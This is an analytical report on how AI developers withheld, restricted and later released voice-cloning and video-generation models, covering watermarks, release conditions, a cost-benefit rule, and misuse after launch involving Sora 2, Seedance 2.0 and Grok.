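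The visible watermark is the only mark that an ordinary viewer can notice without help. Metadata is useful to the public only if a platform keeps it during the upload, reads it and shows a label. If the developer's system, the upload, the platform's software and the label each worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, only about 66% of viewers would see a correct label (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The real rates could be much better or much worse, and OpenAI published none of them in its two posts on Sora's safeguards.

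OpenAI claimed that its search tools could trace videos back to Sora with "high accuracy", but again gave no figure. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* noted that the company gave no external evaluation data in the March post. A useful test would measure how many marked videos the tools recognised after cropping, compression and re-recording, and how often they wrongly attributed a real video to Sora. A wrong attribution could be serious for someone trying to prove that their footage of a crime was genuine.

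OpenAI has recently made its speech watermarks easier for outsiders to check. It had kept Voice Engine's watermark detector private. On 31 July, it announced in an update to *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) that supported audio from GPT-Live now contained SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind. Anyone could check a file with a public tool, and organisations could build the check into their own software.

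Public access seems the better choice, although a forger can now keep altering a clip until the tool stops recognising it. OpenAI did not publish figures on how well the watermark survives editing, so it is unclear how much work that would take.

The tool is also poorly suited to the fraud that people fear most. A grandparent who hears what sounds like a sobbing relative asking for bail money has no file to upload and very little time. A phone company could in principle check calls automatically, if the watermark survived the low sound quality of a phone line. Even then, a voice without a watermark could be fake, since the caller might have used a system that does not add one.

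## Deciding which capabilities to withhold

A developer can withhold a risky capability if it finds its consent checks and watermarks too weak or has not built them yet. Meta and Microsoft each withheld two whole models in 2023 and 2024, while OpenAI and Google have more often restricted a single feature. The companies usually gave a reason but seldom said exactly what would lead them to lift the restrictions.

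### What a developer can hold back

The strictest choice is to withhold the whole model. The developer may publish samples and a paper, but outsiders can't run the model. A developer can also keep only the weights private and offer the model through its own servers, as OpenAI did with both versions of Sora.

Other restrictions apply to only part of a working product. Google, for example, limits the use of Gemini Omni Flash to change speech in existing videos. A developer may leave a feature on but exclude certain subjects, such as public figures or minors. It may also limit who can use the product, or where.

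These restrictions protect different people. A minimum age for users keeps children off the service, but it does not stop an adult from making a video of a child. Preventing that requires a limit on who can be depicted. A regional limit gives victims little protection, because a clip made in Canada can be used to defraud someone in France. Regional limits are more useful to a company that wants a small trial or is unsure about the law in a particular country.

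Narrow restrictions also take more work to enforce than withholding a whole model, which only requires a company to keep the model's files secure. A ban on videos of public figures, for example, raises the same problems as a list of protected voices.

### Voicebox and its successor

In June 2023 Meta announced Voicebox, a speech model that could match the style of a two-second audio sample. Meta trained it on more than 50,000 hours of public-domain audiobooks to predict a missing stretch of speech from the transcript and the surrounding audio. It could therefore replace a few words in the middle of a recording without changing the rest, which could help a podcaster fix a slip of the tongue but also let a forger insert a false sentence into a genuine speech.

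Meta withheld the Voicebox model and its code "because of the potential risks of misuse". It published samples and a paper that explained how to build a classifier to distinguish Voicebox's output from real speech. The Independent noted that Meta did not point to specific harms. Meta set no condition for a later release and wrote that it would not publish the model "at this time".

By December 2023 Meta was offering more access to a more capable system. *Audiobox* (2023) introduced a successor to Voicebox, built on the same framework, that scored over 30% higher at matching a range of speech styles. Meta gave the model to a hand-picked group of researchers under a research-only licence and invited others with experience in speech research to apply to study its safety.

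Meta also put a demonstration online. It watermarked all its output, and to add a voice, users had to read aloud a prompt that changed every few moments.

The order of events suggests that Meta was more willing to share the technology once it had these safeguards, although it never called them the condition for releasing Voicebox. By February 2026 the demonstration was no longer available, and Meta gave no reason. Meta could close it easily because outsiders had only used it online.

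### VALL-E 2 and the claim of human parity

Microsoft announced VALL-E 2 in June 2024 as the first zero-shot voice-cloning model to reach "human parity". In *VALL-E 2* (2024), 20 native speakers of American English judged the results. In a test with 40 speakers, the judges rated from 1 to 5 how much each clip sounded like a sample of the person's voice. Clones averaged 4.61, while genuine recordings averaged 4.13. Clones can score higher than genuine recordings in this kind of test, probably because they copy the mood and sound quality of the sample, which vary from one real recording to the next.

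The evidence was weaker for a second group of 60 speakers with more varied accents. Microsoft's project page, *VALL-E Family*, defines parity as scoring better than real recordings on accuracy, naturalness and similarity, but in this group the clones never beat the real recordings on similarity. The best version tied at 4.47 with a three-second sample, and scored 4.26 against 4.74 for real speech with a ten-second sample. Microsoft therefore claimed more than its results showed, but the clones were still good enough to make impersonation a serious concern.

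Microsoft called VALL-E 2 "purely a research project" and said it had no plans to put it in a product or give the public access. It warned that the model could be used to fool voice identification or impersonate a specific speaker. It said any real-world version that could copy new speakers should include a way to confirm that the speaker approves and a model that detects synthetic speech.

These conditions are much clearer than anything Meta said about Voicebox. But Microsoft described what a responsible product would need, and did not promise to release VALL-E 2 once it had built those things. The statement was still on the page in July 2026. Microsoft sells voice cloning through its personal voice service, so it evidently does not object to cloning itself.

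Microsoft withheld the model but described its training in detail in the paper. The researchers used 16 graphics processors, a public collection of audiobooks and open-source audio software, so a skilled group could try to reproduce the model. Like OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, the decision mostly hindered people who could not build such a system themselves.

### VASA-1 and Copilot Portraits

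VASA-1, which Microsoft announced in April 2024, turns one photograph and a voice recording into a video of the person talking. It can produce up to 40 frames per second, fast enough for a live conversation. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain in *VASA-1* that the system separates a person's appearance and identity from their head position and facial expression. One part generates movements to suit the speech, and another applies them to the face in the photograph. The same movements can drive almost any face, which makes VASA-1 flexible but also suitable for impersonation.

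Xu and colleagues acknowledged that danger but noted that the videos still contained recognisable flaws and that a detector could distinguish them from real videos with 97.8% accuracy. Neither protection is likely to last, because later versions will probably have fewer flaws and the detector had learned to recognise the output of this particular model. The researchers also used VASA-1's videos to train more general forgery detectors and reported an "obvious improvement" in early tests. A developer can therefore use a model to improve defences without releasing it to the public.

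According to The Stack, Microsoft said on 15 April that it had no plans to release a demonstration, API, product or further technical details until it was certain that people would use the technology "responsibly and in accordance with proper regulations". Biometric Update reported that some observers thought building a powerful video-cloning tool and then warning against deepfakes was a bit like inventing dynamite and warning that it could blow things up.

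Microsoft's condition for releasing VASA-1 is nearly impossible to check. A company cannot be certain how other people will use a tool, and Microsoft did not say which regulations it had in mind or who would judge whether they were adequate.

About 17 months later, VASA-1 apparently reached the public in a restricted form. On 29 September 2025, Microsoft began testing animated faces for spoken conversations with Copilot, its AI assistant. Tech Edition's *Microsoft gives Copilot AI human-like faces for real-time chats* cites a post on Copilot's Discord chat server saying that the faces used VASA-1. *Microsoft Copilot tests portraits using VASA-1 AI* (Gülen, 2025) also names VASA-1 as the underlying technology.

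Microsoft's announcement, *Introducing a more immersive chat experience with Copilot Portraits*, describes 40 preset faces, which the company deliberately made stylised instead of photorealistic. A limited group of adults in Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States could use them. Microsoft also limited session length and total daily use to encourage what it called healthy usage. Those time limits address the risk that people will spend too long talking to an artificial companion, a risk that has little to do with deepfakes.

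Portraits kept the part of VASA-1 that is useful for a chatbot, a face that moves naturally as it speaks, but left out the ability to animate a photograph of anyone the user chose. This was a sensible compromise. However, Microsoft did not mention VASA-1 in the announcement or explain whether its 2024 condition had been met. Microsoft also continued its research on talking faces, and *VASA-3D* (2025), a project page from November, presents a system that makes a 3D talking head from a single image.

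### Movie Gen, withheld as too slow and expensive

Meta announced Movie Gen in October 2024. One of its models could take a photograph of a person and put them in a new video, which raised many of the same concerns as VASA-1. But Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, gave practical reasons for not releasing a product soon. He wrote on Threads that Movie Gen was still expensive and took too long to generate a video.

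Meta did not set a maximum cost, generation time or safety score for a later release. In June 2025 it introduced a video tool that it said Movie Gen had inspired. The tool restyled short videos with preset prompts, so a user could change the lighting or a person's clothes without getting the full model. As with Portraits, the public received a narrower product based on research the company had kept to itself.

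### The first Sora's likeness pilot

When OpenAI released the first Sora in December 2024, it did not let most users upload photographs or videos of people for Sora to animate. Anyone with access could generate video from a written description of a scene.

This distinction protects private individuals in particular. A video model may have learned what a film star looks like, but it probably can't depict somebody's neighbour from a name alone. An uploaded photograph shows it what the neighbour looks like. When users tried names, OpenAI rewrote their prompts to make the result less likely to resemble a private person.

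Users in the pilot had to be at least 18 and could not upload images of minors. OpenAI applied stricter thresholds for sexual content to image uploads than to written prompts. A separate filter flagged prompts that might put people in harmful or misleading scenes, and OpenAI intended to closely review videos of recognisable individuals.

OpenAI said the monitoring would help it understand how valuable the feature was to users and adjust its safeguards. Learning from users is a better reason for a pilot than delaying a launch, because real users may do things that testers did not think of. But OpenAI did not disclose how many people were in the pilot, how it chose them, how long the pilot would last or what level of abuse would end it. Without a measure of success, outsiders cannot tell whether the pilot justified the looser rule OpenAI had adopted for Sora 2 by March 2026.

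### The decisions compared

The table includes the cases from earlier sections. "None reported" means that the company's public account of the decision mentioned none.

| Case | What the developer held back | Who it consulted | Red-team evidence published | Stated condition for release | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voicebox, Meta, 2023 | The model and code | None reported | None reported | None | Still withheld; a successor had an online demonstration, now closed |
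| VASA-1, Microsoft, 2024 | The model, any product and further technical details | None reported | None reported | Certainty of responsible use under "proper regulations" | Reportedly used in Copilot Portraits |
| VALL-E 2, Microsoft, 2024 | The model | None reported | None reported | Speaker approval and a detector for any real-world version | Still withheld in July 2026 |
| Movie Gen, Meta, 2024 | The models | Filmmakers and online creators | None reported | Lower cost and faster generation, by implication | Full models withheld; Meta launched a simpler editing tool |
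| Voice Engine, OpenAI, 2024 | Custom voices, except for about ten partners | Officials, media, creative and civil-society groups | None reported | Speaker authentication and a no-go list | Eligible customers can make custom voices, apparently with newer models |
| GPT-4o voice, OpenAI, 2024 | All voices except the presets | More than 100 external testers | Yes, with scores | None | Newer voice models offer custom voices to eligible customers |
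| First Sora, OpenAI, 2024 | Uploads of people, for most users | More than 300 artists and other early users | Yes, with scores for some risks | Lessons from the pilot, with no set target | Sora closed in April 2026 |
| Sora 2, OpenAI, 2025 | Realistic images of people as uploads, at launch | External testers; studios and agencies told shortly before launch | Yes, with scores in six categories | No set target | OpenAI relaxed the rule by March 2026, then closed Sora |
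| Copilot Portraits, Microsoft, 2025 | Photorealistic and user-supplied faces | None reported | None reported | Feedback before a wider launch | Began as a limited trial in three countries |
| Gemini Omni Flash, Google, 2026 | Changing speech in existing videos | Specialist internal testers | Method described, without scores | A safe way to offer the feature | Restricted as of May 2026 |

The public knows least about decisions to withhold a model entirely. Developers usually publish red-team results in a system card at launch, so a model that is never released may not get one. Meta and Microsoft could still have published any tests that persuaded them to withhold Voicebox and VASA-1, so that other developers could learn which dangers to look for.

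The conditions for Voice Engine and VALL-E 2 were the clearest, because an outsider could at least see whether a company had built a consent check or a detector. But neither company said how well the safeguard had to work, so a consent check that anyone could defeat with a recording would have met the condition as written.

A model can also remain "withheld" long after a similar capability has reached customers. Audiobox, Copilot Portraits and OpenAI's Custom Voices all include part of what their developers had once withheld. Because a model's name may disappear, checking whether a decision lasted requires tracking the capability.

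### Who decides, and by what rule

When OpenAI launched the first Sora, it had a formal procedure, the Preparedness Framework, that covered one relevant risk. The framework sets out how the company judges whether a model could cause severe, large-scale harm. Under the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI would deploy a model only if it scored "medium" or lower in every tracked category once safeguards were in place. The company's leadership made the decision with advice from a group of employees, and the board could overrule leadership.

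OpenAI's risk categories at the time of Sora's launch were persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI had no evidence that Sora posed a significant risk in the last three. It accepted that Sora could pose a persuasion risk through impersonation, misinformation or social engineering (manipulating people into giving up money or information). The system card listed safeguards against this risk but did not give Sora a score. For GPT-4o, OpenAI had rated persuasion risk as low for voice and just inside medium for text.

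Persuasion is not a very good measure of the harm voice and video models can do. For GPT-4o, OpenAI tested whether the model could shift people's political opinions. But a fraudster with a cloned voice only needs to sound like a grandson in trouble, and can do that without changing anyone's political opinions. Non-consensual intimate imagery harms the person shown even if it persuades nobody.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories in April 2025. The revised framework tracked biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

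A voice or video generator is unlikely to reach a dangerous level in any of the three remaining categories, so in practice OpenAI governs these models through its usage policies, product filters and pre-launch testing. These rules can be strict about what users may make, but they do not state publicly which test result would stop a launch. Removing the persuasion category probably changed little for Sora, which OpenAI had released without a persuasion score. But that category was the only part of the framework that would have required OpenAI to decide which result would stop the launch of a media model.

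Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) includes a chapter on how the company makes release decisions, with a section on its programme for sensitive uses and emerging technologies. In its entry for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, through which companies describe their own practices, Microsoft lists impact assessments, threat modelling, customer feedback and red-teaming among the exercises that inform its decisions. The entry describes the evidence Microsoft collects in general, but does not explain who decided to withhold VASA-1 or what evidence they had.

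Google named the internal council that reviewed Veo 3, but Meta did not say who made the decision when it withheld Voicebox. At both, the final decision-makers work for the company or oversee it.

### A simple rule for release

A developer could start with a simple comparison. It should release a capability if the benefit exceeds the misuse that its safeguards miss, after subtracting the misuse that would have happened anyway with other tools. In symbols, it should release if

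B > H × (1 − r) × (1 − s)

B is the benefit to legitimate users beyond what they could get from existing products. H is the harm abusers would cause with the new tool if nothing stopped them. The recall of the safeguards is r, so 1 − r is the share of harm that gets through. A share s of that remaining harm would have occurred with another tool.

In an example with invented numbers, a voice-cloning service would give honest users $2 million of extra benefit over a year. Fraudsters would use it to attempt 10,000 scams, each costing a victim $5,000 unless the safeguards blocked it. The safeguards would block 90%, leaving 1,000 scams, but 70% of those would have happened anyway with a rival's tool. Release would therefore add 300 scams and $1.5 million of harm. This is less than the benefit, so the rule favours release.

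Small changes to these invented inputs can reverse the answer.

| Change to the example | Added harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.5 million | Release |
| Recall falls from 90% to 86% | $2.1 million | Withhold |
| The average loss rises from $5,000 to $7,000 | $2.1 million | Withhold |
| Only 50% of the scams would have happened anyway | $2.5 million | Withhold |
| Only 50% would have happened anyway, but recall rises to 95% | $1.25 million | Release |

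In the original example, the decision changes if the share of scams that would have happened anyway drops below 60%. This share is also the hardest input to measure. A developer can estimate recall by testing its filters, but it cannot easily find out what a fraudster would have done without its product. The developer also has a reason to guess high, because a high figure makes release look harmless. If several companies each assume that criminals would otherwise use the others' tools, all of them may release products that none would have released alone.

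Even when full release passes the test, a partial release may be better. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a version with only preset voices would provide $1.2 million of benefit and add $100,000 of harm. Its net benefit would be $1.1 million, compared with $500,000 for full cloning. A developer that considered only whether to release the whole service would release it and miss the better option. Microsoft seems to have found a compromise of this kind with Portraits, since a chatbot's lifelike face doesn't have to be a stranger's.

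The rule also has a moral weakness, because it adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. Cheaper audiobooks for thousands of listeners do not compensate a woman whose former partner makes a sexual video of her. For some harms, a fixed prohibition is more appropriate than a calculation, and developers already prohibit sexual content involving minors on this basis. The calculation is more useful for capabilities where the typical harm is financial and the developer can limit it.

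A developer that plans to publish a model's weights should require a larger margin, because it cannot reverse the decision if its estimates are wrong.

### Caution, cost, legal exposure or publicity

A company may withhold a model because it fears misuse, because the model is expensive or could lead to lawsuits, or because the model attracts more attention when it sounds dangerous. Several of these reasons can apply at once, and the company may mention only the most flattering one.

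Cost is a good explanation for Movie Gen, since Cox gave it himself. It is a much weaker explanation for VASA-1. Xu and colleagues trained its two main parts in about ten days on one workstation with four graphics processors, and the system could generate video in real time. A company of Microsoft's size could easily have afforded a public demonstration. The VALL-E 2 model was also modest, although the researchers did not estimate what it would cost to offer it to millions of people.

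A company acting out of caution would probably offer more once it had better safeguards, but still leave out the most dangerous feature. Audiobox and Portraits fit that pattern. So does the first Sora's pilot, because OpenAI restricted a feature that artists had told it they valued. The vague explanation for Voicebox fits less well, because a company that had studied the dangers carefully should have been able to name some of them.

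A company worried about being sued over fake videos would adopt many of the same restrictions, such as limits on uploads of real people. Microsoft's reference to "proper regulations" suggests that the law was at least part of its thinking on VASA-1. Copyright probably doesn't explain the restrictions on Voicebox or VALL-E 2, because both models were trained on public-domain or freely available audiobooks, but their developers could still have worried about liability for impersonation.

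A company that withholds a feature mainly to avoid lawsuits would still offer it where the law is lenient, while a company worried about victims would restrict it everywhere. Comparing countries with different laws is therefore one way to tell which motive a company has. Microsoft launched Portraits in only three countries, but the trial was small and all three have large English-speaking populations, so the choice of countries does not settle which motive it had.

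Press coverage gives some support to the publicity explanation. The headline of Live Science's *AI speech generator 'reaches human parity'* called VALL-E 2 "too dangerous to release". Journalists chose that phrase. Microsoft described the model as a research project with potential risks. But Microsoft's claim of human parity lent itself to dramatic coverage, and nobody outside the company could test the claim because the model was withheld.

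Researchers normally publish papers about their models, so an announcement alone is weak evidence of a publicity stunt. The known cases of withholding also exclude any model that a company withheld without telling the public, which makes withholding look more closely tied to publicity than it may be.

The best evidence of why a company withheld a capability would be records from the time of the decision. Minutes of the release meeting would show whether the discussion was mostly about victims, running costs or lawsuits. Red-team results from before the announcement would support caution as the reason, especially if the company had set a limit in advance and the model had exceeded it. An estimate of the cost per video would test Meta's explanation for Movie Gen. Legal advice is usually confidential, but an independent auditor could read it and report whether it had determined the outcome.

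Companies could also make their reasons easier to test by stating in advance what would lead them to release a model. If Microsoft had written in 2024 that it would release VASA-1 with preset faces once its detector reached a certain accuracy, outsiders could have compared that promise with what it did in 2025. A company that meets its own condition and still withholds the model probably has another reason. If it releases the model without meeting the condition, either it was not very concerned about the risk to begin with or it wanted something else more.

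## What happened after release: Sora 2, Seedance 2.0 and Grok Imagine

Developers base their launch restrictions on guesses about where harm will come from, and the complaints after launch show how good those guesses were. OpenAI published detailed plans for Sora 2. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, first offered its video generator Seedance 2.0 only in China. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened Grok Imagine to paying subscribers with a setting for sexual content. All three later tightened their rules, mostly after outsiders objected.

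### Sora 2's launch limits

OpenAI opened the Sora app to all its staff a week before it released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. At release, only people in the United States and Canada with an invitation could use it. They could not upload videos or use Sora to alter existing footage. OpenAI also blocked videos depicting public figures and any other real person who had not opted in through the cameo feature.

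OpenAI listed the invitations among its safety measures in the system card, but said in the launch announcement that they were meant to ensure that people joined with their friends. Both reasons may be true, but friends of existing users are not necessarily less likely to misuse the app. OpenAI did not tie the number of invitations to a safety result in either document.

The app also spread quickly, with more than a million downloads in about a week and a half, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026). Some of the people who downloaded it were still waiting for access, because anyone in the two countries could install the app and ask to be notified. Invitations limited who could make videos, but anyone could watch clips reposted on other sites, and the people shown in them might not have heard of Sora.

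### Dead people, actors and film characters

Despite the block on real people, Sora allowed historical figures, and users soon made insulting videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and other dead celebrities. King's daughter, Bernice, and the actor Robin Williams's daughter, Zelda, publicly asked people to stop sending them AI videos of their fathers.

On 16 October 2025, OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had paused depictions of King while it strengthened its safeguards for historical figures. Representatives of recently deceased public figures could also ask OpenAI to block depictions of those figures. The cameo system could not protect people who had died, so protecting them depended on relatives learning about the videos and knowing whom to contact.

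Living actors, by contrast, complained that OpenAI had not kept its promise to block the use of their likenesses without consent. Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, found that Sora had reproduced his voice and likeness without his permission. On 20 October he issued a joint statement with OpenAI, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies. OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards. It had required living people's consent since Sora 2's launch and needed to enforce that rule better, although MacRumors describes the requirement for celebrities as a change in policy.

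Shortly before the launch, OpenAI told studios that its policy was to let Sora use their copyrighted characters unless they opted out. On 3 October, three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said rights holders would get more detailed control, closer to the opt-in system for people's likenesses. The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the large US studios, responded that OpenAI was responsible for preventing infringement.

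OpenAI had been stricter about music, saying at launch that Sora blocked attempts to generate music imitating living artists or existing works. Because the company had already considered imitation and made a rule against it, its decision to allow film characters by default looks like a deliberate commercial risk, although music may also have been easier to filter.

The studios had enough bargaining power to turn their objections into a contract. In December, Disney agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license its characters to the company, more than 200 of them according to PhoneArena's *OpenAI just killed its most controversial app and lost a billion-dollar investment* (2026). King's estate could attract press attention, and Cranston had his union's support. A private person who appeared in a humiliating video could use the app's reporting button, but OpenAI did not publish how often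 such reports led to removal.

### False news and the call to withdraw Sora 2

In October 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked Sora 2 to make videos supporting 20 false claims that had recently circulated. Sora produced videos for 16 of them, 11 on the first attempt. Five of the 20 claims had come from Russian disinformation campaigns. One video showed a supposed election official in Moldova destroying ballots.

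The result does not necessarily conflict with OpenAI's own test, in which Sora 2's safeguards blocked 95.52% of forbidden political persuasion. OpenAI tested a category from its usage rules, while NewsGuard asked for invented news events. Sora's filters also could not predict whether someone would later post a staged scene as real footage.

NewsGuard's 80% result shows that a user with a false story and a few minutes could often get Sora to make a video supporting it, which was a serious weakness in an app that made realistic news footage easy to produce. Because NewsGuard chose claims that would make good propaganda, the result does not show that 80% of all false stories would get through or that most Sora videos were misleading.

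OpenAI had expected some of this. It acknowledged in the system card that some deceptive content was "highly contextual and not easily detectable by classifiers", and relied on watermarks and metadata to reduce the remaining risk.

In November, the US consumer group Public Citizen called on OpenAI to withdraw Sora 2. It accused the company of rushing the product to market without adequate safeguards, and was concerned about political deception and deepfakes of private individuals. OpenAI kept Sora available and brought the app to Android phones that month.

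The later restrictions seem to have hurt Sora commercially. MacRumors wrote that the new safeguards "killed some of the interest in the app", but it gave no usage figures to separate their effect from the usual decline after a popular launch. If MacRumors is right, some of Sora's early appeal came from videos that its rules should have prevented.

### The end of Sora

OpenAI announced the closure of the Sora app on 24 March 2026, one day after publishing its looser rule on photographs of real people. OpenAI would have been unlikely to relax one of the app's main restrictions if it was about to close the app for being dangerous.

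PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney’s $1B Investment* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was closing Sora to concentrate on business and coding products before a possible stock market listing. Altman reportedly told staff that the company would shut down all its products based on video models and would not add video to ChatGPT. MacRumors, citing The Information, reported that he also said the closure would free resources for OpenAI's next AI models.

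BGR's *OpenAI Is Shutting Down Sora* mentioned reports that OpenAI could be spending more than $15 million a day on Sora. OpenAI did not confirm that figure or give an official reason for the shutdown in its announcement. The disputes may have made Sora less attractive to keep, but nothing in these reports suggests that they were the deciding factor.

The closure also ended the Disney agreement. A Disney spokesperson said the company respected OpenAI's decision "to exit the video generation business" and would continue working with other AI platforms. Disney wanted control over its characters and payment for their use, but had not objected to AI video itself.

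The Sora app went offline on 26 April, and the API followed on 24 September. On 12 October, The Information reported that OpenAI was considering reviving Sora. Its article *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* described the closure as part of a cull of "server-intensive" side projects.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026) reported that OpenAI was in talks with a start-up co-founded by the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former Sora research lead Bill Peebles and the former Dropbox finance chief Sujay Jaswa. The start-up wanted to use Sora in products for filmmakers. It was unclear whether the start-up would receive the model's weights, but the report's source expected it to get enough access to customise Sora substantially.

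Such a deal would raise a new safety problem because many of Sora 2's filters were separate from the model, so another company could run the model without them. OpenAI could require the start-up to keep equivalent filters and submit to audits. Neither report said whether the talks covered safeguards.

### Seedance 2.0 and the delayed global launch

ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 in February 2026. Liberal.gr's *Σύγκρουση Χόλιγουντ–ByteDance για το Seedance 2.0 και την προστασία της πνευματικής ιδιοκτησίας*, relaying US reports, said it was at first available to Chinese users of Jianying, ByteDance's video-editing app. The company planned to add it soon to CapCut, its international editing app. Seedance could generate clips of up to 15 seconds from a written prompt.

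Within days of the release, ByteDance reportedly suspended a feature that generated a person's voice from a photograph of their face. Pan Tianhong, a Chinese technology reviewer, had uploaded his picture and heard speech that sounded very much like him, although he had supplied no recording of his voice. ByteDance then reportedly required users to record themselves before creating a digital double.

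A photograph does not contain enough information to reproduce a particular person's voice. The most likely explanation is that ByteDance had trained the model on videos of Pan and that it had learned to associate his face with his voice. If so, people with many videos online would be most at risk, and a consent check on uploaded audio would not protect them, so ByteDance would have to check photographs too. The suspension was quick but came only after the public had found the fault.

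The larger dispute was about films. A user posted a video of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt, which he said he had made with a two-line prompt. Other clips included a duel between Darth Vader and Deadpool, and a shortened *Lord of the Rings*. Disney sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter and accused it of using a "pirated library" of Disney characters. Netflix, Warner Bros, Paramount Skydance and Sony sent letters too, as The Decoder's *Hollywood copyright complaints force Bytedance to shelve global launch* reported.

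The MPA accused ByteDance of deliberate, "systemic" infringement. SAG-AFTRA joined the protest, and Japan opened its own investigation into the use of anime characters. ByteDance told the BBC that it respected intellectual property and was working on stronger protections.

ByteDance had planned to launch Seedance 2.0 worldwide in mid-March, with an app for consumers and access for businesses through its cloud service, BytePlus. According to The Information, whose report The Decoder summarised, the company suspended the launch while lawyers dealt with the complaints and engineers added safeguards. Because ByteDance had released Seedance 2.0 in one country first, the studios could object before it reached the rest of the world.

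This is the clearest benefit of staged deployment in the three cases, though ByteDance may not have intended it, since companies often launch at home first for ordinary business reasons. The delay also did little about the clips already made in China, which had spread to social media elsewhere and received millions of views.

The new safeguards made Seedance harder for customers to use. Paying users in China reported that it was rejecting harmless prompts much more often. ByteDance also restricted business customers to distributing their videos within China, and reportedly asked for a minimum commitment of 10 million yuan, about $1.45 million, before it would negotiate. That minimum excludes most fraudsters and leaves ByteDance with fewer customers to supervise, but it also excludes small studios, and a large customer could still infringe copyright.

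ByteDance launched Seedance 2.5 on 31 July 2026. It could make 30-second clips, twice the previous length, and accept up to 30 images, ten videos and ten audio clips as references, according to ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). More reference material gives filmmakers better control over how a character looks and sounds, but it also gives impersonators more ways to supply a real person's likeness and voice.

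About two weeks later, ByteDance signed a memorandum of understanding with the MPA, according to Chen's *ByteDance agrees to reel in its AI models to protect Hollywood IPs* (2026). TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026) confirmed that the company had added new safeguards to Seedance. Six months after the first complaints, the studios had gained both a delay and an agreement.

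Some evidence suggests that the safeguards worked. *Seedance 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта*, an article on the Russian games site PlayGround.ru, described a study in which Seedance 2.5 blocked attempts to use the studios' intellectual property. This evidence is encouraging but thin. It also concerns the people and characters with the strongest legal backing, and a filter that recognises Tom Cruise does not protect an unknown actor.

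### Grok Imagine's video mode

xAI launched Grok Imagine in August 2025. It could generate an image and then turn it into a short video. Before the launch, xAI's employees and selected influencers had tried early versions, according to PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025). The first customers were iPhone users who paid $30 a month for SuperGrok. Others could join a waiting list, and xAI expected to open the tool to the public in October.

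Grok Imagine's beta was a staged release by the usual definition, but Musk described it as "optimized for maximum fun", and one of its four video settings was called "Spicy". He said users had generated more than 34 million images within two days. eWeek's *From Taylor to Scarlett* reported that the Spicy setting could produce highly realistic sexual content even when users did not explicitly ask for it.

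Jess Weatherbed of The Verge reported that Grok Imagine produced topless videos of Taylor Swift the first time she used it, although she hadn't asked for nudity. RAINN, a US organisation that works against sexual violence, quoted her account in *Grok's 'Spicy' AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*. One reporter's experience cannot show how often this happened, but a tester who chose the Spicy setting and named a celebrity would probably have found the problem within minutes.

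There is little public evidence of what xAI tested before it released Imagine. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had released its chatbot model Grok 4 without publishing safety tests. Grok 4 is a different product, and xAI may have run tests it did not publish. If xAI did test Imagine for nude videos of real people, either its testers missed an obvious failure or the company released Imagine despite knowing about it.

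### Image editing on X

The much larger scandal in early 2026 involved still images. Users of X, Musk's social network, could publicly ask Grok's account there to alter a photograph. In late December 2025, X added a feature that made editing easier. Users asked Grok to undress women and children, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual positions, and Grok posted the results on X.

Several groups tried to measure the problem. AI Forensics, a European research group, studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. The New York Times published its own estimate in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, used AI to help examine 20,000 of Grok's images and extrapolated to the total, according to The Decoder's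 *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

| Study | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in "minimal attire" | 53% of images |
| The New York Times | Nine days | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% of more than 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 11 days | Sexualised images of adults and children | 65% of the sample, or about 3 million of 4.6 million images |

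The percentages differ partly because the groups counted different things. CCDH also estimated that almost two million of the images showed women, which is close to the newspaper's figure. But these figures do not show how many real people Grok undressed without permission. CCDH did not examine the original photographs or prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* noted. Some images may have shown invented people, or users who had asked for pictures of themselves.

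CCDH's figure of 23,338 sexualised images of children also needs care, because it is an estimate from a sample. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) presents it as a count, stating that Grok had generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. "Sexualised" also covers more than the legal definition of abuse material does in some countries. The published totals imply that CCDH found about 101 sexualised images of children in its sample. If the sample was random and the labels were correct, the true total probably lay between about 19,000 and 28,000, which is very large even at the lower end.

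On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample, or about 29 images, were still accessible on X. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that some images remained available at their direct web addresses even after X had removed the posts.

### How X and xAI changed the rules

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users. X limited the editing feature to paying users on 9 January. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and X added further technical restrictions on 14 January. The timing suggests that regulators and public anger pushed X to act, though it may already have been working on these changes.

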